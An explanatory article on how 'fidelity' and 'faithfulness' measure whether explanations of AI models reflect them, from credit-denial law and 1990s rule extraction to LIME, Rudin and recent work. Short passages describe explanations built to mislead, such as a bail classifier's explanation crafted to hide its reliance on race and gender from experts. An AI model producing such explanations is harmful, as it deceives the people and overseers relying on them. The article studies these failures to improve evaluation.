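# Fidelity and faithfulness as terms for how accurately an explanation reflects an AI model

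## What does it mean for an explanation to be accurate?

Fidelity and faithfulness are terms for how accurately an explanation of an AI model reflects the model. An explanation here means information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. US law sets a standard of accuracy for explanations of refused loans. When a lender turns down an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the principal reasons. If a machine-learning model scored the application and the lender's letter gives the reason as "length of residence", what would make that reason true of the model?

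The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, gives part of the answer in its official commentary. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must give the actual reason even where the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which is an accurate reason if the car's age caused the low score.

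The CFPB stated in 2022 that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms, then withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much else. The duty still stands because neither the withdrawal nor a 2026 revision of the regulation removed the notice requirement, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They read the requirement as a legal demand for faithfulness.

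The letter is false if the model never received the applicant's length of residence as an input. If it did, whether the letter is accurate depends on what one takes the letter to be about.

### Behaviour and decision process

A model's behaviour is what an outsider can observe of it, mainly which outputs it gives for which inputs. Someone with no access to the lender's software could learn a lot about its behaviour by submitting applications that differ only in length of residence and seeing which ones succeed. The model's decision process is the steps and criteria it uses to get from an input to an output.

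Two models can behave identically but work in different ways. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing systems, gives sorting programs as the simplest example. One program might sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item. Another might split the list in half, sort each half and merge the two. Both return the same result for every list, but a step-by-step account of the first would be false of the second.

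So "length of residence" is accurate as a guide to behaviour if a longer residence would have changed the decision. It is accurate as a report of the process if the model used this factor and gave it the weight the letter implies. An explanation is often accurate in both ways, but being accurate in one doesn't guarantee that it is accurate in the other.

### The kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A person can read the whole of a points-based scorecard, or of a short decision tree, which sorts cases by one question at a time. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such models self-interpretable because they are their own explanations. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language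 model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation of this kind, but later experiments cast doubt on that. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites this episode in arguing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, so the explanation usually comes from a separate tool that someone applies after training. One option is a surrogate model, a simpler model built to imitate the complex one. The builder feeds many inputs to the complex model, records the outputs, and fits a small tree or a linear formula that reproduces them. A widely used tool called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explainer) does this around a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of one application, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model to the answers. *Trustworthy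 AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, gives the formula:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the complex model, *x* is the case being explained and *g* is a candidate surrogate. The term *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on inputs close to *x*, π defines what counts as close, and Ω penalizes *g* for complexity. LIME picks the surrogate with the lowest sum of *L* and Ω. *L* compares only the outputs of *g* and *f*, and no term in the formula refers to anything inside *f*.

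A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) writes it as a vector *e* = [*e*₁, …, *e*_D], with one entry for each of the *D* features. For an image, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap laid over the pixels. SHAP, another common tool, uses a method from game theory that treats the features as players and the model's output as a payoff to divide among them. The categories overlap, since the coefficients of a LIME surrogate also serve as an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most attribution methods calculate associations relative to some chosen reference data, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The applicant therefore can't infer from a large number beside "length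 of residence" alone how another two years at the same address would change the output.

Written reasons are explanations in ordinary language, such as the lender's letter or a language model's account of its own answer. A false one can be hard to spot because it may describe the input correctly but mention facts that played no part in the decision. *Pando* (2026) tests explanation methods on models with a planted decision rule, so the real reason for each answer is known. In one illustration, the model answers "yes" because the oversight level is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A true written reason mentions those fields. The false one mentions an unauthorised user, a request complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50, which are all correct about the input but didn't affect the decision. Phillips and colleagues review studies of "choice blindness", in which people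 similarly gave reasons for selections they had never made.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, or a small group of similar ones, while a global explanation covers the whole model. For example, logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and converts the sum into a probability. The list of coefficients is a global explanation, and the products of those coefficients and one applicant's figures are a local explanation of that applicant's score. The lender's letter is local, and it could be accurate for this applicant while giving an auditor very little information about how the model scores everyone else.

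### Right, convincing, or true of the model

Fidelity and faithfulness concern whether an explanation is true of the model. People who ask whether an explanation is good may instead be asking whether the model is right about the world or whether the explanation convinces its readers.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. Decision accuracy is whether the model's output is correct, such as its prediction of whether a loan applicant would default. They separate the two because an explanation can correctly describe how the model reached a wrong decision, and an engineer needs that description to fix the fault.

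Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a medical classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background looks wrong to a radiologist, who expects it to mark the tumour, but it correctly shows what the flawed model relies on.

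Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show the difference between an accurate explanation and a convincing one. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly true of the model but would convince nobody. One could instead ask people which features *they* would rely on and present their answers as the explanation. They would find it entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model. Cases between these extremes are harder to judge. If an explanation shows a film-review classifier relying on "the" and "a" and ignoring "awesome", either the model has learned an odd pattern from its training data or the explanation is false, and the oddness alone isn't enough to determine which.

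An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Mistaking an inaccurate explanation for the model's actual reasoning can cause harm, as in their other example, where a judge believes a convincing but untrue explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

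Even careful work can let plausibility influence how fidelity is assessed. Lago and colleagues recommend assessing the two independently, but they would examine a method's fidelity only after it passes on plausibility. Taken literally, that order would rule out the heatmap that exposed the flawed classifier. In a survey reported in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 11.6% of respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct but expected them to be, because the explanations matched their expectations. A larger group, 41.9%, did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

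### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

A lender can eventually check a model's predictions against whether borrowers repay or default. But for a complex model, nobody has the true explanation to compare a candidate with. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) both start from this difficulty. Asking experts to judge the explanation measures only its plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

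Researchers can have full access to a neural network and still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers who hold a network know every weight, can calculate the output for any input, and can alter any part and run it again with perfect precision. But knowing each multiplication does not tell them which features of the input the network has learned to represent or what procedure it follows with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the decision process as not directly observable. That seems right for the steps and criteria a person would want to hear about, though not for the underlying arithmetic. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions about what a true explanation would look like.

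One way around the problem is to test explanations on a model whose process is already known. *Pando* does this with planted rules. Lago and colleagues describe a "white box check", which runs an explanation method on a transparent model such as a decision tree and compares the result with the tree's actual branches. This is about as close as the field gets to checking explanations against known correct answers, and a method that fails on a small tree deserves little trust elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because a large network trained on real data may work in ways that nobody would have thought to plant, and the check doesn't directly test any explanation of that network.

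Even complete knowledge of a model would not always settle whether an explanation is accurate, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Four factors count against a refused applicant, and the lender's letter has room for two. Late payments raise the model's risk score by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise it by 4, but only in combination. An attribution method called Baseline Shapley starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Short history and heavy use each add 4 when switched after the other and nothing when switched before it, so each averages 2, and the letter lists late payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either the short history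 or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter would.

Although nothing about this model is hidden, the meaning of "principal reason" is ambiguous. It could be the factor with the largest share of the responsibility or the one whose correction would help most. The CFPB accepts various methods of selecting reasons, so it does not decide between these meanings. Shanklin and colleagues conclude more generally that an explanation is accurate or inaccurate only with respect to a definite claim, and that a list of factors or numbers does not specify that claim.

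Researchers use both fidelity and faithfulness for an explanation's accuracy, but not always with the same meaning. Lago and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the model's internal mechanisms and treat faithfulness as a synonym. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, fidelity is how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg use faithfulness for accuracy about the model's reasoning and fidelity for how well an explanation can mimic its decisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use faithfulness for both, with "behavioural faithfulness" for matching the model's outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for matching its internal steps. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines fidelity as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, who call this faithfulness.

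## Where did the two words come from?

"Fidelity" and "faithfulness" both go back to the Latin *fides*, meaning faith or trust. English took "fidelity" from the related noun *fidelitas* by way of French, and built "faithfulness" on "faith", which came from *fides* through Old French. In everyday use, either word can mean a spouse's loyalty or a translation's accuracy.

Fidelity also has an older engineering sense in sound recording, where it means how closely the reproduced sound matches the original. Companies sold record players as "high fidelity" decades before anyone tried to explain a neural network. A loudspeaker can reproduce a violin with high fidelity although it works nothing like a violin. The researchers who applied the word to neural networks in the 1990s measured something similar, though it is unclear whether they had audio in mind.

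### Fidelity and the extraction of rules

In the late 1980s researchers began turning trained neural networks into if-then rules that people could read. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the work to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 to explain the inferences of an expert system built on a network. The extracted rules were a second model, so researchers could ask how accurately they described the network as well as the world.

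Towell and Shavlik (1993) already asked both questions in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Their method groups a unit's connections by weight and rewrites the unit as a rule such as "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold, then A". They warned that such rules make errors "of omission and of commission" with respect to the network, because the weak connections the rules leave out can add up. It was hard to keep these errors few without rewriting the whole network as rules.

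Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, listed four qualities of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. They restated the list in a later book chapter, *Extracting rules from trained ANNs*. Rules are accurate if they classify new examples correctly, consistent if repeated runs on the same network produce the same rules, and comprehensible if there are few of them with few conditions each. Rules have high fidelity if they can mimic the network's behaviour "by capturing all of the information embodied in" it.

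They measured fidelity as percentage agreement on test data, even though capturing all the information sounds like a requirement about the inside of the network. They treated access to the inside as a separate matter, which they called translucency. "Decompositional" methods derive rules from the weights of each unit, while "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs. Fidelity was measured the same way for both, so reading the weights raised a method's score only if it made the rules match the network's outputs better.

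Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted model and the network give the same classification. Their program, Trepan, is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree as a surrogate for the network. Trepan also uses fidelity to grow the tree, first extending the branch where it could gain the most agreement, which is one that many examples reach and where the tree and network often differ. On four data sets, the finished trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Agreement was lowest for recognizing promoters, a type of DNA sequence, and highest for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes.

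The promoter figures show how fidelity differs from accuracy. The network classified 90.6% of the test examples correctly and the tree 87.6%, a gap of 3 points, yet the two disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. A sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. These percentages imply that the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements, and each of these correct answers lowered its fidelity.

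Zhou pointed out that when the network misclassifies a case, rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity but lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the reverse. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want an accurate and readable classifier, and ignore accuracy if they want to understand the network. Researchers trying to understand the network shouldn't be pleased when the rules outperform it, because such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

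That last phrase refers to the decision process, although the score Zhou was defending compares only outputs. Zhou also explained fidelity as requiring that the rules "faithfully exhibit the behavior" of the network. So even in the field that had made fidelity a technical term, Zhou used "faithfully" to explain it.

Interest in extracting rules faded after the 1990s and has recently revived, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers. The definition of fidelity stayed the same. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), Schaaf, Huber and Maucher adopted both the 1995 list and Craven and Shavlik's percentage. Small trees often imitate deep networks badly, so Schaaf and his colleagues changed the network's training to make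 the network easier for a tree to copy. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) extends the measure to any readable model that approximates a black box, and applies it in rule extraction "and likewise in XAI" (explainable AI).

By then, "fidelity" also appeared in general surveys. In a 2018 survey of methods for explaining black-box models, Guidotti and colleagues used it to mean how well an interpretable model imitates the black box. Jacovi and Goldberg cite them for this sense.

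### The supposed coinage of "faithful"

The origin of "faithfulness" is less clear. In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg write that, to their knowledge, "faithful interpretability" was coined in "Harrington et al. (1985)". That work is *Harvey Friedman's research on the foundations of mathematics* (1985), a collection of essays about a mathematical logician, not about machine learning.

Logicians use "interpretation" for a translation between formal theories. A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. To interpret a theory *T* in a theory *S* is to translate the language of *T* into the language of *S* so that *S* proves the translation of every theorem of *T*. The interpretation is faithful if *S* proves no other translated sentences. Writing φ for a sentence of *T* and φ^τ for its translation, a faithful interpretation satisfies

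$$T \vdash \varphi \iff S \vdash \varphi^{\tau}$$

where ⊢ means "proves". For example, take the theory of groups, which are sets with a kind of multiplication, and read its sentences unchanged within the theory of commutative groups, where the order of multiplication makes no difference. Every theorem about groups in general still holds, so this is an interpretation. But *xy* = *yx* is now provable, and it isn't provable for groups in general, so the interpretation is not faithful.

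The footnote's source within the collection is probably a chapter by Smoryński, which *Friedman-Reflexivity* (Visser, 2021) lists among its references. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (Visser, 2018) cites Smoryński's discussion of a theorem by Friedman about faithful interpretations. According to the theorem, if a consistent theory with finitely many axioms can encode sequences and interprets another theory whose theorems a computer could list, then it also interprets that theory faithfully.

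Logicians were using the expression long before 1985. Feferman, Kreisel and Orey used "faithful interpretations" in the title of a 1962 paper, according to a 1975 review from the Association for Symbolic Logic. The term kept its logical meaning afterwards, for instance in Riemenschneider's 1997 working paper *How to Prove Faithfullness of Elementary Theory Interpretations*.

So the footnote is mistaken about the origin of the idea, and the 1985 volume is probably not the source of the machine-learning term. The two senses are loosely similar, since a faithful interpretation adds nothing that the original theory didn't prove, and a faithful explanation shouldn't add reasons that the model didn't use. But a logician's interpretation is a mapping between two sets of sentences, and it doesn't explain a model's decisions to a person. The machine-learning use more likely came from ordinary English,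 in which people have long called translations and portraits faithful.

### LIME and the turn to language

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used both words in the paper that introduced LIME, the surrogate method described earlier. They promised explanations that were "interpretable and faithful", called the faithfulness requirement "local fidelity", and described the term *L* in their formula as a measure of how "unfaithful" the surrogate is near the case in question. They meant that a locally faithful explanation corresponds to how the model behaves around that case. Up to this point, both words described how well an explanation matched the model's behaviour.

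"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, presents one experiment as a test of whether explanations are faithful to the model. The experiment used classifiers simple enough to read, each limited to ten features per prediction, and found that LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those features. A surrogate could match the classifier's outputs and still fail this test by relying on other features that vary with the ones the classifier used.

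Jacovi and Goldberg credit the LIME paper with reinforcing the term "faithful", and several other papers they cite use it in their titles. Carmona and colleagues had used it in 2015 for representations extracted from latent variable models, which explain data through unobserved quantities. Wu and Mooney used it in 2018 for explanations of answers to questions about images. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, both as an example of "faithful" and as a source for "fidelity".

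In the same year, language researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's answers. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Craven and Shavlik's percentage measures how often a decision tree classifies new examples the same way as a network. It was of little direct use in this dispute because a heatmap over the words of a sentence doesn't classify anything. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a workaround in which people see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output. The difference between trees and heatmaps probably helped faithfulness take hold in language research, where there was less need for a word already tied to a percentage, and habit probably helped too.

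The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg found that other researchers used "accountability", "trustworthiness", "descriptiveness" or "descriptive accuracy" for roughly the same quality, and they listed transparency, fidelity and robustness as related terms. Some researchers wrote "explainability" and took faithfulness for granted. Jacovi and Goldberg believed that "faithful" was the most common choice, but gave examples rather than a count. They defined faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, which emphasized the process more than the LIME paper's wording had.

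They also raised a more important problem than the choice of label. Many papers didn't name the quality they were evaluating, and some confused faithfulness with plausibility, which also had other names, including persuasiveness.

### Who uses which word now

Faithfulness is now the usual word in research on language models. The 2024 survey by Lyu and colleagues has "faithful" in its title and organizes the field around the idea. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the internal parts of a network do, have also adopted the word, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi in 2025. *Pando* and other recent work on language models belong to a literature in which an explanation may be a paragraph of text or a claim about a network's internals, and researchers can seldom calculate percentage agreement without further steps.

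Fidelity remains common where the explanation is itself a model, especially for tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as loan applications or patient records. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still define it as how well rules extracted from a network mimic that network, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses nearly the same sense. But the type of data doesn't determine which term is used. Shanklin and colleagues (2026) write about credit decisions, which also involve tabular data, and use faithfulness. Their explanations are lists of factors, which can't classify applicants as a model can.

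Usage for images is mixed. Lago and colleagues (2025), writing about medical devices, prefer the term fidelity, but their definition is much closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness than to Craven and Shavlik's percentage. These papers are enough to show that a reader can't infer the meaning from the word, though too few to show how common each usage is within a field.

Research on graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, departs furthest from the 1990s definition. In that field, "fidelity" usually refers to a perturbation test, which changes or removes parts of the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A 2020 survey by Yuan and colleagues describes one version that removes the parts an explanation marks as important and another that keeps only those parts. Language researchers run very similar tests by deleting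 or keeping words, and call the results comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg class both as measures of faithfulness.

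## Can an explanation match a model's outputs and misstate its reasons?

An explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's decisions while citing a factor the model never uses. This is the main reason to give fidelity and faithfulness different meanings.

A lender's model approves applicants who earn at least 50,000, and it uses no other information. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 live in zone 1 of a city and 500 in zone 2, and the model approves 500. Explanation A is the rule "approve if the applicant lives in zone 1". Explanation B is the rule "approve if income is at least 52,000". Most of the better-paid applicants live in zone 1, so A matches the model's decision for 950 applicants. B matches it for 940, all but the 60 who earn at least 50,000 but less than 52,000.

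A is the better explanation by percentage agreement, the measure of fidelity that dates from the 1990s. But switching every applicant's zone while keeping incomes the same changes all of A's decisions and none of the model's.

| | Rule for approval | Agreement with the model | Decisions that change when the zone is switched | Agreement after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Income at least 50,000 | – | 0 | – |
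| A | Lives in zone 1 | 950 | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | Income at least 52,000 | 940 | 0 | 940 |

B names the right factor but has the threshold wrong, so an applicant earning 51,000 who relied on it would wrongly expect a refusal. A refused applicant who relied on A might move house, which wouldn't change the decision. A still predicts next month's decisions in the same city slightly better than B does. Testing A on more applicants from that city wouldn't reveal that it names the wrong factor, because the link between zone and income would hold for them too.

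Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such models use. A model that includes race could therefore mimic COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS doesn't use race directly. Rudin says only that this is possible, because COMPAS's formula is secret.

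An explanation can also hide a factor that the model does use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail classifier that relied on race and gender, then generated an explanation of it that left both out and mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's actual rules. The paper also proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still hide features when those it is allowed to mention carry enough information to reconstruct the ones it leaves out.

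### The assumption that links outputs to reasoning

Why would anyone take agreement with outputs as evidence about reasoning? Jacovi and Goldberg trace the practice to what they call the model assumption. As they put it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found this assumption underneath existing tests and left open whether it is true. They draw two corollaries from it:

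- An explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions.
- An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it explains.

They describe fidelity as a direct application of the assumption.

The phrase "if and only if" joins two claims. One is that the same reasoning always produces the same predictions, which is a safe enough assumption for a model with no randomness. This claim supports the second corollary, because a rule that gives a different decision can't be a complete account of the model. The other claim is that the same predictions always come from the same reasoning. Inferring faithfulness from high fidelity depends on this claim, but it is false, as the two sorting programs described earlier show. A method that described both programs correctly would give two different explanations, and under the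 first corollary, that would count against the method.

The loan example also contradicts the assumption. Suppose everyone in zone 1 earned at least 50,000 and nobody in zone 2 did. A would then agree with the model on all 1,000 applicants but still name a factor the model never uses. The original version, where agreement is 95%, also requires assuming that closer agreement in outputs means closer reasoning. A and B are a counterexample to that second assumption.

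Under the second corollary, A and B are both unfaithful because each errs on some applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg think such all-or-nothing verdicts are unproductive, since any explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it somewhere that a critic can find. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which might vary with the task or the region of inputs. Percentage agreement is a matter of degree, but it doesn't measure how accurately an explanation identifies what the model used.

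Naming a score "faithfulness" doesn't by itself solve this. For explanations that can simulate a model's output, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as how well they approximate that output, and treats fidelity as the same thing. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from two more demanding-sounding properties. Consistency means that two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency means that if the explanation of one case also holds for another, the second case gets the same prediction. For a surrogate decision tree, they show, the two come to the same number:

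$$m = \sum_{\pi} \mu(C_\pi)\,\Pr\big(f(X) = f(X') \mid X, X' \in C_\pi\big)$$

Here *C*_π is the group of cases that reach one leaf of the tree, μ is that group's share of all cases, *f* is the model, and *X* and *X′* are two cases drawn at random from the group.

A and B are both trees with a single question, so the formula applies to them. If the 50 applicants on whom A errs are split evenly between the zones, each zone contains 95% of one decision and 5% of the other. Two applicants from the same zone then get the same decision with probability 0.95² + 0.05², so A scores 0.905. Under B, the 440 applicants above the threshold were all approved, while the 560 below it include 60 approvals, so B scores 0.893, again lower than A. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that their scores depend on the population of cases and may need recalculating wherever someone uses the system. In a city where income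 had nothing to do with zone, A's score would fall sharply.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that separate explanations of a complex model "must be wrong" in some cases, because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

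This isn't true of every separate explanation if it is read as a claim about outputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a neural network into a list of rules that gives the same class as the network for every possible input. The method works from the network's weights and requires inputs that come in categories, such as colours or income bands. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The method divides the possible inputs into groups within which the unit follows a single linear formula, then combines these groups layer by layer to find which inputs give a positive answer.

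The rule list has 100% fidelity by construction and could replace the network, which fits Rudin's argument. But Rudin also says the original model would then be interpretable, and that doesn't follow. For a network with nine hidden units that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, the full list has 12,802 rules. When Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example, 553 remained, and these agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases.

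Rudin's worry about the remaining cases is well founded. On a data set about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, the shortened list agreed with the network on 94.5% of test cases, but on only 53.8% of the cases the network got wrong. A Trepan-style surrogate tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of test cases, but on only 38.5% of those errors. An engineer looking for the cause of a mistake would be using these explanations where they are least reliable.

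An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still leave out much of how the model produces them. Lal and Mithal illustrate their method with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe, and the extracted rules amount to "ripe if it is red and either medium or big". The weights show that each of the network's two hidden units detects this combination, and that either one alone would be enough to produce the answer. The rules would be identical if the network had only one of these units. The rules also list the features in a fixed order, which Lal and Mithal imposed to make the search faster. The network has no such order, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the rules that it checks colour before size.

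An explanation can also avoid error by covering only some of the cases a model decides. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), each explanation is a partial rule that accounts for one positive decision. On three credit datasets, the model gave no negative decision to any test case that satisfied one of these rules. For LIME's explanations, the corresponding error rate ranged from 3.33% to 19.78%.

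Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects to Rudin's standard itself. Science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and scientists routinely build deliberate distortions, called idealizations, into their models. This answers the complaint about the 10% well, but it defends B better than A, because a reader can allow for a slightly wrong threshold but not for a factor that has nothing to do with the decision.

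Rudin also argues that an explanation that performs almost identically to the model might use completely different features. This argument does not depend on imperfect agreement between the two. Rudin would rather call such explanatory models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

### What can someone outside the model test?

However, if two accounts of a model imply the same output for every possible input, someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs will never find evidence for one over the other. It is therefore unclear what they would be asking for if they also demanded the "real" process.

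Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, made a classic version of this point against Chomsky and his followers. He imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences, and who end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's behaviour, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Native speakers learned neither grammar, and Quine asked what it could mean to say that one of them guides these speakers unconsciously. He argued that if the claim makes sense, it must connect with how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, and the evidence for it must go beyond which sentences they accept.

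The reply answers the loan example fairly easily. A agrees with the model on most existing applicants but not on every possible one, and we can show the difference by switching the zone, without looking inside the model. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) prove more generally, in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, that if two inputs differ in a single feature and receive different decisions, an explanation in which that feature has no influence is detectably false. Many measures of faithfulness already work this way. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published criteria using only the model's scores for the original input and for altered versions of it. Such tests still check only the model's behaviour, but they cover far more of it than a test on past applicants does.

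In practice nobody can try every alteration, since even thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion combinations. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who has only a record of past decisions may not find any two applicants who differ in only one feature.

According to a theorem in *SIFT* (2026), a test restricted to one family of interventions can't distinguish mechanisms that respond identically to all of them, however much data it collects. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare a network whose units feed back into one another with one whose units form a one-way chain. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both networks produce each result with the same probability, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Also recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of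 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials.

The reply is right about people who can see only inputs and outputs, but wrong that process beyond behaviour is untestable in general. An internal recording is an observation in observable circumstances, which is what Quine asked for. A lender's engineers can make one even though a refused applicant can't. They would need to record enough, since He and colleagues show that leaving out a single unit can make different mechanisms indistinguishable again.

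Such differences also arise in networks that were not built to demonstrate them. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units they found that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses one word for both behaviour and process. The paper, which concerns models that control robots, separates "behavioral" faithfulness, which can be assessed from observed reasoning and actions, from "mechanistic" faithfulness, which requires evidence from interventions on the intermediate steps. Schneider and colleagues distinguish "decision fidelity", whether the explanation lets someone derive the right decision, from "explanation fidelity",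 how closely it matches a trusted reference explanation.

### Matching the model and missing the task

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, has a different concern, despite the title. The paper is about surrogates that match a network closely but miss what makes the network predict well. Whether they state the network's reasons correctly is a separate matter. Eshbaugh fits a linear surrogate *g* to a network *f* and calculates a "linearity score":

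$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

For numerical predictions, a fidelity score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting their average.

On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate's predictions scored 0.92 against the network's. Eshbaugh then scored predictions against the actual costs in the same way. The network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not capture. That explains why the surrogate did no better than the ordinary linear model, but not why it did worse.

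In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%, which was not in the training data. The surrogate predicted house prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top 10%. Fidelity stayed the same because it doesn't involve the actual prices.

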